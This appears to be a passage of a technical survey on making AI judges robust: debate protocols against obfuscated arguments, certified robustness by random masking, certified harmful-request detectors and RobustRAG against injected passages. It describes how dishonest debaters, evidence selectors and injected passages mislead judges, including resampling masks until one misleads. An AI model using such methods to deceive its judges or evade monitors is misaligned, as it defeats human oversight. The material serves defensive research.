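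Limited room to quote evidence is rarely a problem if one item settles the question, since a single quotation is enough. It becomes a problem if the truth depends on many small items. In the ten-item file, for example, the score is 3–3 after each side has had three turns.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges weigh the missing item correctly. *MisleadQA* (2026) pairs questions with a true claim that suggests a wrong answer but doesn't apply to the question, such as a fact with a different scope. The claim often misled models, even when they could separately identify it as out of scope. Adding the correct information almost eliminated this effect. The correct information did not eliminate the effect of a false claim that did apply, especially when the false claim came first.

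This is encouraging for a debate in which both sides can quote only true items. But Xu's judges also saw both sides, and they still picked one side in a fifth to a half of the conflicting cases, even with a prompt that argued against doing so. The results probably differ because the added information in *MisleadQA* answers the question outright, while the evidence in Xu's files supports both sides. An opponent can therefore expect to correct a selection of evidence that hides a plain answer. If the right verdict is "it depends", showing the other side may only change which side the judge picks.

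### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

On hard questions, the opponent may know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could point to the false half of the range because he could count the primes himself. Suppose instead that a debater supports a false claim with an argument of 100 plausible-looking steps, exactly one of which is wrong. If the opponent has to guess which step is wrong, it will be right one time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge checks the named step, finds it sound and has no reason to reject the claim.

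In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so questioning it won't help. The judge also can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest argument with 100 sound steps would look the same. Elasky and colleagues say that this analysis doesn't directly apply to their format. Their tasks also avoid the worst of the problem, since a wrong program usually fails on some input that a critic can find.

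Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their protocol no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw:

1. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
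4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and so on until the judge can check what remains.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 0.99. If the prover doesn't know which step is wrong, it can't find an estimate to attack, because 0.99 is the right estimate given what it knows. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The judge then has no reason to accept the conclusion, even though nobody has found the error.

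An honest prover whose 100 steps are all true would also lose under the same estimates. The prover knows that each probability should be 1, but an error of only 0.01 is hard to win a dispute over. The guarantee therefore requires stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the verdict on the main claim. An argument that needs all 100 steps is not stable, but one that needs any 60 of 100 independent checks to succeed is, because lowering each probability from 1 to 0.99 leaves the conclusion almost certain.

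An honest debater with a stable argument can win without much more computing power than its opponent. Nobody knows how many hard questions have stable arguments. A conclusion that rests on many separate observations probably has one, for the same reason that changing a few items in a file doesn't overturn a large majority. A long mathematical proof usually needs every step, so it is stable only if the estimator can be almost certain of each one.

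## Guarantees from random masking

A verdict that rests on many separate items should survive a few bad ones, and for some judges this can be proved. The method is randomized smoothing, in which the judge gives a verdict on many randomly disturbed copies of an input and the most common verdict wins. Researchers first used it against small changes spread over a whole image, adding random noise to every pixel of each copy. Hiding most of the image in each copy works better against an adversary who changes only a few pixels but can change them completely.

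The defence in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) keeps k randomly chosen items in each copy of the input, hides the rest, and has the judge vote on what is left. An altered item can influence a vote only if the copy includes it, so when k is small, the alteration cannot affect most votes.

### How the certificate works

Suppose the input has d items and the adversary alters r of them. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k items from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid every altered item. The chance that a random copy includes at least one altered item is therefore

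D = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

When a copy leaves out all the altered items, the judge receives the same input as it would have without the attack, so it casts the same vote. The attack can change at most a share D of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes had been for the leading verdict, so if its share was p before the attack, it keeps at least p − D. It still wins as long as p − D is more than one half. The certified radius is the largest r for which this holds.

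This argument does not depend on how the judge works, what the attacker knows, or what the attacker puts into the altered items. It applies equally to a tiny image classifier and to a language model.

In the ten-item file with k = 3, the right verdict gets 98 of 120 votes, a share of 0.817. If the adversary alters one item, 84 of the 120 sets exclude it, so D is 0.30 and the right verdict keeps at least 0.517 of the vote. If the adversary alters two, only 56 sets exclude both, so D rises to 0.53 and the guarantee no longer holds. The certified radius is 1, the largest possible here, because a second alteration splits the file 5–5 and ties the vote.

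The choice of k matters a great deal:

| Items in each copy | Share for the right verdict | Safe share after one alteration | Safe share after two | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.517 | 0.283 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.417 | 0.139 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0 |

Larger copies make each vote more reliable but also more likely to include an altered item. With seven items in each copy, every vote is right, but the certificate has a radius of 0, so it does not cover even one alteration. The verdict would still survive one alteration, since 100 of the 120 votes would be right. The certificate is weaker than this because it is calculated as if an altered item flipped every vote it enters. A radius of 0 therefore means only that the proof failed, and an attack may not exist.

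For an image of 36 cells with four in each copy, the numbers are:

| Altered cells | D | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0.805 |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.466 | 0.966 |
| 6 | 0.535 | more than 1 |

Even a unanimous vote certifies at most five cells.

If changing one item would change the verdict, the radius is 0 by definition, whatever method is used. A question whose answer appears in only one sentence of a long document therefore can't have an L0 certificate, because an adversary can change the answer by rewriting that sentence.

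### Estimating the vote by sampling

The judge can vote on all 120 copies of the ten-item file, but there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi therefore used 1,000 random copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They replaced the observed share with a lower limit that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence.

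Suppose the judge votes "7" on 9,000 of 10,000 copies of a digit. The lower limit is about 0.895, which is enough to certify eight altered pixels. If the judge had voted "7" on 90 of only 100 copies, the limit would be about 0.836, which is enough to certify six.

At 95% confidence, the procedure may overstate the true share for up to 5% of inputs. A developer who certified a million verdicts this way would have to allow for as many as 50,000 overstated shares. Stricter confidence has little effect on the radii, though. When Levine and Feizi repeated their main tests with 99.9% confidence and 100,000 copies, the median radii did not change.

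The verdict also comes from a sample of copies, while the certificate applies to the majority vote over all possible copies. The procedure therefore abstains if the leading classes are too close to separate. This happened on 0.45% of MNIST images when each copy kept 45 pixels and on 5.65% when it kept 5. These abstentions result from a split vote, whereas the judges trained against a dishonest selector abstained when the evidence was inadequate.

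The judge has to learn from masked images, and it helps if it can tell a blank from a real pixel. Levine and Feizi encoded blanks with a value that no real colour can have. Filling them with the average grey instead lowered the median radius on MNIST only from 8 pixels to 7, since few real pixels have exactly that shade. Another method from the same year replaced the hidden pixels with random colours, so its classifier couldn't tell which pixels were real. Its median radius was 4 pixels on MNIST and only one colour value of one pixel on ImageNet.

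### Trading accuracy for radius

Researchers usually summarize these certificates by the median certified radius, the largest r at which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Pixels in each copy | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 74.9% | 0 |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
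| MNIST | 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

When the copies keep fewer pixels than at the best setting, both accuracy and radius fall because the votes become too unreliable. Keeping more pixels raises accuracy but reduces the radius. The loss of accuracy from masking is small on MNIST but large on photographs. Ordinary networks of the same designs reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, about 15 percentage points higher than random masking achieved at the settings with the largest radius.

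The ImageNet medians also don't show how the certificates are distributed. With 500 pixels kept, the classifier was right on barely more than half of the images, so the median drops to 0 if even a few of those have no certificate. Among images with a certificate, the median radius was 63 pixels with 500 kept, 33 with 1,000 and 16 with 2,000. Even with a unanimous vote, the formula allows at most 69, 34 and 17. The votes on these images must therefore be close to unanimous already, so a better classifier would hardly extend their radius and would mostly add certificates for images that now have none.

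These radii are still small compared with the number of pixels attackers change. Sixteen pixels are 0.03% of an ImageNet photograph, while the attacks in the earlier section changed 50 or 150. Nobody knows whether the classifier can withstand changes larger than the certified radius but smaller than the best known attack. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier and needed a median of 31 pixels to change its classification or make it abstain, compared with 9 for an undefended network. The true median therefore lies between 8 and 31. It is probably well below 31, because their attack predates the stronger searches of the 2020s.

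### Larger radii since 2019

The first improvement was to count the runner-up's votes, because requiring a majority wastes evidence when there are many classes. A leading verdict is also guaranteed if it leads the runner-up by more than 2D, since the attack can take at most D from the leader and add at most D to the runner-up. For example, suppose the leading class has 50% of the vote on an image of 36 cells, and nine other classes share the rest equally. The majority rule certifies nothing, but the second rule certifies two altered cells, because D is then 21.3 points and the lead of 44 points is more than twice that.

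Levine and Feizi had proved both rules and used the majority rule, because estimating every class's share at once increases sampling error. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, applied a better method for estimating all the shares together. With five altered pixels, the proportion of images both correctly classified and certified rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Their new bound on the radius made a negligible difference by itself.

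The more important result is that the bound is tight. For any larger radius, it is possible to construct a judge with the same vote shares whose verdict changes or ties. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, so later methods had to use other information, such as fixed groups of pixels, the shape of the data or the network's internals.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divided the pixels into fixed groups with no overlap and trained a separate small classifier on each group. An altered pixel then reaches exactly one vote. Changing that vote cuts the leader's margin by at most two, so the certified radius is half the margin, rounded down. If nine classifiers each see four of 36 cells and vote 8–1, the margin is 7 and the verdict survives any three altered cells. (A tie-breaking rule can subtract one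 from the margin.)

This guarantee is deterministic, so it involves no sampling or confidence level, and it requires one verdict per group. On CIFAR-10, the best setting used 115 groups and took 7 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.4 seconds for random masking. The guarantee also holds if the attacker altered the same pixels in the training images, because this affects only the classifiers that see those pixels.

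A run-off between the two leading classes increased the radii further. In the second round, every classifier votes for one of those two, so classifiers that first voted for another class also help decide the result.

| Method | MNIST radius | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 radius | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking, Levine and Feizi's bound | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Random masking, Jia and colleagues' bound | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
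| Fixed groups, set for a radius of 10 | 10 | 96.1% | 10 | 75.0% |
| Fixed groups, set for the largest radius | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

Part of the progress in the radius columns came from accepting lower accuracy. The fairest comparison is at a radius of 10, where fixed groups were more accurate than random masking by 3 percentage points on MNIST and about 10 on CIFAR-10. This is probably because each small classifier always receives the same pixels and can specialise in them, while a masked classifier must handle any selection. Spacing each group's pixels evenly across the image, rather than grouping them at random, also raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified by up to 15.6 percentage points.

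An adversary confined to one small patch is easier to certify against than one who can alter pixels anywhere. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, showed the judge one vertical band of the image at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 such bands, counting those that wrap around the edge, so the judge can classify every band and the results can be counted as votes. If each band is four pixels wide, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels touches eight of them. Their best classifier was right on 83.8% of unaltered images and was certified against any such patch on 57.6% of images. Hammoudeh and Lowd, who did not assume that the altered pixels form a patch, certified 41.6% of images against 24 altered pixels.

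*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes Box-NN, which classifies images by distance instead of voting. Each class is represented by a set of boxes, each giving an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, and the image gets the class of the nearest box. Altering one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so it narrows the difference between two distances by at most two. If the nearest "7" box is 40 pixels away and the nearest box of any other class is 67 away, the difference is 27, and altering any 13 pixels cannot change the class.

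Box-NN's median radius was 13 pixels on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, where Levine and Feizi's original method reached 16. Box-NN does better at larger radii, but several settings of the voting methods certify more images against very small attacks. Box-NN is also hard to train. Pal and colleagues trained it successfully on images of digits and clothes, but they describe training it on more complicated images as an unsolved problem, so it is still some way from being usable for judges of documents or code.

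### Proofs for an unmodified judge

All of these methods replace the judge with a different and usually less accurate one. An exact verifier leaves the judge unchanged and tries to prove that no set of r alterations can change a particular verdict.

The basic step resembles Globerson and Roweis's treatment of deleted features. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the worst r alterations are to the r pixels that can lower it most. A neural network isn't a weighted sum, so a verifier bounds each layer above and below with linear functions and uses those bounds instead. The bounds are loose, and they get looser as r grows, until the proof fails.

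In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) found the smallest convex shape that contains every image differing from the original in at most r pixels. A simpler shape with almost the same volume gives much weaker bounds, because it lets the adversary count the single most damaging pixel r times. Using the smallest shape made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest problems.

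*FocusBranch* (November 2026) goes further by dividing the problem into cases. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so checking each is impractical. Its verifier first tries to prove all the cases at once. If that fails, it splits them into families, such as all attacks that include at least two pixels from a certain region, and tries again with the tighter bound each family allows. It passes the few remaining cases to an exact solver. Before a run, it tests a sample of families to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest.

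With five altered pixels, *FocusBranch* proved 641 of 740 cases, or 86.6%, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. The 740 cases exclude images that the network misclassified or that a known attack had broken. Of all the images tested, 58% had a proof at five pixels and 33% at six.

A typical radius of five pixels is smaller than the 8 to 13 of the methods above, but verification doesn't reduce accuracy or add computation when the judge gives a verdict. However, the networks in the five-pixel tests were small, with at most about 4,500 neurons, and most images came from MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the tests allowed only three altered pixels, and the verifier proved four of five cases. A language-model judge is far too large for this verifier, so voting is the only method here that could be applied to one.

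### The averaged judge in the pixel experiment

The average over all 58,905 masks in the 2026 pixel experiment is already a smoothed judge. It is random masking with d = 36 and k = 4, although *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* calls it an ensemble. The proof still holds when the judge averages probabilities instead of counting votes, because each mask's probability lies between 0 and 1 and can shift the average by no more than a vote would. Since the experimenters evaluated every mask, a certificate for this judge would be exact.

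It wouldn't cover much on the harder images. On whitened CIFAR-10, the judge was right on 31.0% of single masks, so the true class gets 31.0% of the votes on an average image. A correct verdict needs more than 61.1% to withstand even one altered cell under the majority rule. At most 51% of the images can have that much support, since otherwise the average would be higher. (The runner-up rule might certify some others.)

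### Why the certificate does not stop a selector

If 95% of an image's masks lead the judge to the right class, the table for 36 cells shows that this verdict withstands any four alterations, which is close to the best the method can offer. But a selector can still mislead the judge by choosing any one of the remaining 5%, about 2,900 masks.

The certificate guarantees that an adversary who alters a few cells can't change the result of the vote. It doesn't cover a consultant who chooses a single mask to show the judge, because then there is no vote. Even if the majority increased from 95% to 99.9%, the consultant would still have about 59 misleading masks to choose from.

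The guarantee therefore requires the judge's side to draw the sample. An agent that controls the number of draws can keep drawing random masks until it gets a misleading one. If 5% of masks are misleading, it will find one within 60 draws about 95% of the time, and the mask it submits will look like any other random mask.

The draw also must not depend on what the items contain. The 2018 pixel judge, as OpenAI describes it, learned from six pixels drawn at random from the non-black part of each digit. Suppose a digit has 150 non-black pixels and an attacker whitens ten black ones. The chance that the draw includes at least one of the ten is about 33%, compared with about 7% if the six were drawn from all 784 pixels, because whitening the ten adds them to the smaller non-black pool. The formula for D would therefore greatly overstate the guarantee for that judge. Similarly, a developer who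 samples masks has to draw them after the input is fixed, or an attacker could alter the pixels that happen to appear in the most masks.

Smoothing the evidence after a selector has chosen it doesn't help either. If the hostile selector in the ten-item file sends its three opposing items and two supporting ones, seven of the ten possible sets of three have an opposing majority, so the vote goes to the wrong verdict. If it sends only the three opposing items and each copy keeps one, the vote for the wrong verdict is unanimous. D for one altered item is then 1/3, and the false verdict gets a valid certificate with a radius of 1. The certificate proves that the verdict is stable around the input the judge received, but the hostile selector chose that input.

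### Checking every mask

The matching guarantee against selection comes from an exhaustive check, which runs one judge on every mask the rules allow for one image. If every verdict is either right or "don't know", no selector, however capable, can mislead that judge on that image. This guarantee is stronger than the soundness rates in the earlier section on abstaining, which depend on how good the dishonest selector in the test was.

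The check is strict because a single misleading mask is enough to fail it. Even on plain MNIST, the frozen judge in the pixel experiment would fail on at least 39.4% of images. A judge that can abstain has a better chance of passing because it can decline masks that fit two classes.

Testing a random sample of masks can't replace checking all 58,905. If 10,000 random masks of an image all give the right verdict, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of all masks give the wrong one. That is as good as certainty for a vote over masks, but it could still leave a selector up to 17 misleading masks to choose from.

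The check needs the complete image and the true answer, so a developer would normally run it on test images before deploying the judge. Anyone who has the complete image when the verdict is due can average over random masks instead of accepting a selector's choice.

The number of possible masks grows quickly with the amount of evidence shown. A consultant who may show 4 quotations out of 100 has 3.9 million options. A small classifier could check them all, but a language model would need a great deal of compute to do so. With 10 quotations out of 100, there are 17 trillion options. *FocusBranch* shows that a verifier can sometimes rule out trillions of cases without checking each one, and bounding a network's output is easier when a cell is blanked than when it can take any colour. But showing 4 cells out of 36 means blanking 32, and the verifier has difficulty with six alterations even on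 networks far smaller than a language model.

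## Guarantees for text and retrieved documents

Random masking also works on text, but a useful vote is harder to get than on images. An altered word appears in every copy that doesn't hide it, so the majority vote is guaranteed to survive one altered word only if the copies hide more than half of the words. The best setting on handwritten digits hid 94% of the pixels and still left most digits recognisable, but text rarely stays understandable when so much is hidden. If a copy hides five of the ten words in "Does the contract allow the tenant to keep a dog", the judge may see only "the", "contract", "the", "a" and "dog", which would fit a question about whether the contract forbids dogs just as well.

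Meaning is also spread less evenly over words than over pixels. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so verdicts with a radius of 0 are more common for text than for images.

Insertions cause a separate problem because they move everything that follows. Compared position by position, "The tenant may keep a dog" and "The new tenant may keep a dog" match only in the first word, so the L0 distance between them is almost as large as if the whole sentence had been rewritten. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In this example, it is 1.

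### Masking, replacing and deleting words

| Smoothing method | What happens to some words in each copy | Attacks the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A visible blank takes their place | Replaced words |
| Random replacement | Other words from the vocabulary take their place | Replaced words |
| Random deletion | They disappear and the gap closes | Replaced, inserted and deleted words |

Random replacement has a small theoretical advantage over masking. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) proved that, at the usual noise levels, random replacement certifies at least as large a radius as masking for the same share of the vote. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two methods gave the same radius in 11 of 12 comparisons.

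Random deletion covers insertions because texts of different lengths can produce the same copy. If deletion removes the word "new" from the longer sentence about the tenant, the shorter sentence could have produced the same copy.

Suppose each word disappears with a fixed probability q, the right verdict has a share p of the vote, and the adversary makes m edits of one kind. If the edits are insertions, all m inserted words disappear from a copy with probability q^m. The right verdict still has a share p among the copies where this happens, so it is guaranteed at least p·q^m of the whole vote. Similar reasoning gives the other two rows. In this example, q is 0.9 and p is 0.95.

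| Edits | Guaranteed share | After one edit | After five edits | Most edits a majority survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | p·q^m | 0.855 | 0.561 | 6 |
| Replacements | p − 1 + q^m | 0.850 | 0.540 | 5 |
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − p)/q^m | 0.944 | 0.915 | 21 |

Deletions do little damage because the copies had already lost most of the words anyway.

The same formula shows why this is a poor defence against instructions aimed at a judge. To guarantee that a verdict with 95% of the vote keeps its majority after ten words are inserted, each copy must lose about 94% of its text. A 100-word answer would shrink to about six words. That may be enough to tell that an article is about sport, but not to check a calculation.

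Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so a single deletion rate doesn't suit every input. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the rate with the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because an adversary who adds a word also changes the rate. On four language tasks, its certificates were stronger than earlier ones at the same certified accuracy, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy.

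Their main result is that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 100-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that would correspond to only about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

### A certified safety detector

Chen and colleagues certified language models that judge whether a request is harmful. They instructed GPT-4o to label each request "safe" or "unsafe" and to choose "safe" when in doubt. They made random replacements in each copy of a request at a rate of 10%, and a second model tried to repair the damaged text before the judge read it.

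The table gives the average certified radius in tokens over 50 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench.

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Masking did better for both Llama models despite the theorem, which compares the methods at equal vote shares. Masking marks each missing word with a blank, so the repair model doesn't have to identify which words are wrong, as it does when words are replaced at random.

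These radii are possible despite the rule that copies must hide more than half of the words, because the detector needs far less than a majority of copies to look unsafe. It flags a request if at least 0.0046% of them do, or 46 in a million.

Suppose 99.5% of the masked copies of a harmful request look unsafe, and an adversary then alters two tokens. Both tokens are hidden in only 1% of copies. In the worst case, the adversary makes the other 99% look safe, and 0.5% of all copies still look unsafe. That is 5,000 copies in a million, so the detector still flags the request.

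The result depends heavily on the threshold. With masking, the radius averaged over three of the detectors was 1.64 at the chosen threshold, 1.15 at 0.1%, 0.89 at 1% and zero at 10%.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless requests. If none of 100,000 copies of a request looks unsafe, the true share of unsafe-looking copies is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. But they checked the threshold on the same harmless requests they used to set it, so they have no independent estimate of how often the detector would flag harmless requests in use.

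A threshold this low can work for this detector because deleting a few words rarely makes a harmless request look dangerous. It would probably not work for a judge that grades answers, because the judge would have to reject any answer that looked wrong in 46 copies out of a million. A correct proof with a tenth of its words missing will look wrong far more often than that.

The guarantee limits how easily an adversary can get a harmful request past the detector, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a harmless request look harmful. It also doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

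Certification also required a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. With 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking would have fallen from 1.64 to 1.39.

### The human bound

A radius of 2 is small, but a much larger one would not always be desirable, because a good detector should change its verdict if changing three words makes a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens that would have to be removed from each request to make it harmless. The human bound is one less than this number, and is the most changes for which a correct verdict could be expected to stay the same. It averaged 2.12 tokens, so GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is close to the limit.

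The comparison is rough because the estimates come from the researchers' own annotations, with no second set to check them against. The true limit may be lower. In one of their examples, changing a single word, from "hack into" to "log into", makes a request about a corporate network harmless.

The bound also applies to the detector only if the detector's labels match people's judgments of what is harmful. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama 3 detector, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the human bound. GPT-4o could fill in the harmful words from context even after an adversary had removed them. If the annotations are right, the certificate guarantees that the detector will flag some requests that no longer ask for anything harmful.

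For longer texts, smoothing becomes the main limit on the certified radius. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, which raised the human bound to 14.60 tokens. The certified radius for Llama 3 with random replacement at a 25% rate was only 6.62. Because the noise sometimes destroys all the important words at once, no certificate based on the same noise and threshold could have exceeded 7.96 on average.

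In a test of a narrower attack that leaves the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, the average radius for Llama 3 rose to 6.41 with random replacement. This radius can grow without limit as the noise increases. But a large radius is misleading here as well, because adding "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions arguably makes the request harmless.

### Certificates with gaps in the proof

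Replacing words with synonyms might disturb a text without making it unreadable. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to drop a text's least important words. It then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. The table shows the average radius, in words, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 2,000 examples per task.

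| Task | Masking | A language model fills the blanks | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Making and processing the copies was about 6.8 times faster than having a language model fill the blanks.

These radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The proof requires that an altered word have no influence on copies that hide it, but a synonym normally depends on the word it replaces. The formula also includes a factor for how often an altered word changes a vote, which Wang and colleagues approximate by assuming that the overlap with altered words is independent of the judge's prediction. An adversary would choose words for which that assumption fails. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, but an adversary might change which words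 are kept.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Llama 3 that masks the user's words but keeps the developer's instructions intact. It also trains the model to recognise harmful requests from partial text. In the paper's results, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

But their published rule for the radius is too generous. Suppose a request has ten words, each copy keeps five, and 60% of the copies lead to the right verdict. Each word appears in half of the copies, so an adversary who alters one word could cut the share that lead to the right verdict to 10%. The rule would still certify the verdict, because the lead is 20 points and the rule's required lead works out to zero. The correct requirement is a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible. The 1.2%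 doesn't depend on this rule, but it measures only how the known attacks performed, so it isn't a guarantee.

### A vote over ten passages

Documents are easier to certify than words because each one can make sense by itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. A judge that checks claims against search results works similarly. If it reads all the passages together, a single malicious passage can mislead it about the others or contain instructions to ignore them.

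*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. It splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. In the simplest version, each group is a single passage, and the model's answer from it counts as one vote for an option on a fixed list.

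The adversary can inject m passages at any rank, which pushes the m lowest-ranked originals out of the top ten. The verdict is safe if its lead among the remaining originals is greater than m. The table shows the worst case, in which every displaced passage had supported the right verdict.

| Votes from the ten original passages | One injected passage | Three injected passages |
|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 8–2, right | 6–4, right |
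| 7 right, 3 wrong | 6–4, right | 4–6, wrong |
| 4 right, 6 without an answer | 3–1, right | 1–3, wrong |

The second row is the ten-item file again. Whether three injections change its verdict depends on how the passages are ranked. If the three opposing passages are at the bottom, the injections displace them instead of supporting passages, and the right verdict wins 7–3.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should be treated as the same answer. Xiang and colleagues tried two solutions. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and gives the model only the keywords whose counts reach a threshold to write a final answer from. To certify the result, the program identifies which keywords an adversary could push over the threshold or keep under it, runs the model on every combination, and checks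 that the final answer is always right. If there are too many combinations, it counts the question as uncertified.

The second solution combines the answers one token at a time. For each possible next token, the program adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to it after reading each passage. No probability exceeds 1, so one malicious passage can reduce the leading token's advantage by at most 1.

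The table gives results for ten passages, one of them corrupted, using the keyword method for written answers. Certified accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly no matter what the corrupted passage contains.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Mistral-7B | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama 2 7B | 78% | 69% |
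| RealtimeQA, written answers | Mistral-7B | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, written answers | Llama 2 7B | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, written answers | Mistral-7B | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, written answers | Llama 2 7B | 56% | 31% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Both models are also several generations old. Still, the gap between the two kinds of answer is large enough to trust, so a judge that chooses from a short list of verdicts is a better candidate for this method than a model that writes its answers freely.

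Reading passages separately hardly reduced accuracy on the RealtimeQA questions that needed written answers. Mistral got 69% right with ordinary reading and about the same with the keyword method. RobustRAG does ten separate readings but took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary reading, because each one is much shorter.

In tests with real attacks, at most 15% produced the adversary's chosen answer, compared with more than 90% for the most successful attacks on ordinary reading. The certified figures, which cover every possible attack, are much worse. With five of the ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy was zero.

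### Verdicts that need two passages

A judge can usually answer each question in these tests from one passage. Suppose instead that a judge has to decide whether a project overspent. One passage gives the limit as $50,000, and another records payments of $62,000. Together they show that it did, but a judge that reads only one of them can only answer "I don't know".

Voting over pairs of passages doesn't solve this. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and only one contains both figures. A malicious passage appears in nine pairs, so it could outvote the correct pair 9–1 even if the other 35 give no answer. Larger groups are more likely to contain both figures, but they produce fewer votes and let a malicious passage corrupt more of the evidence. When Xiang and colleagues put three passages in each group, one version of their method recovered the seven points of ordinary accuracy it had lost, but its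 certified accuracy fell.

They suggest splitting such questions into parts that one passage can answer. The judge would first establish the limit, then the payments, and then compare the two. This works if several passages state each figure. If only one gives the limit, an adversary can tie the vote by injecting another passage with a different limit, and then no way of reading the evidence will produce a certificate.

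A judge that reads passages separately cannot draw inferences across them, and many of the jobs that automated judges do require such inferences. Finding a contradiction in a transcript requires two statements, and checking a step in a proof requires the earlier steps it depends on. Separate reading would also protect against true fragments that together suggest a false link, such as the posts about the Charlie Hebdo attack, because no single post contains the link.

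### Certifying the evidence instead of the answer

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps several passages together without running the language model on each group. It forms every subset of a given size from the retrieved passages and turns each subset into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It looks for the subset whose embedding is most tightly surrounded by more than half of the others. It then averages the embeddings of the passages in that subset and passes the result to the language model.

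The method requires most subsets to be free of malicious passages. As with the ten-item file, if it draws subsets of three from ten passages, it can tolerate one malicious passage but not two. If it draws pairs, it can tolerate two malicious passages, which leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but not three, which leave 21.

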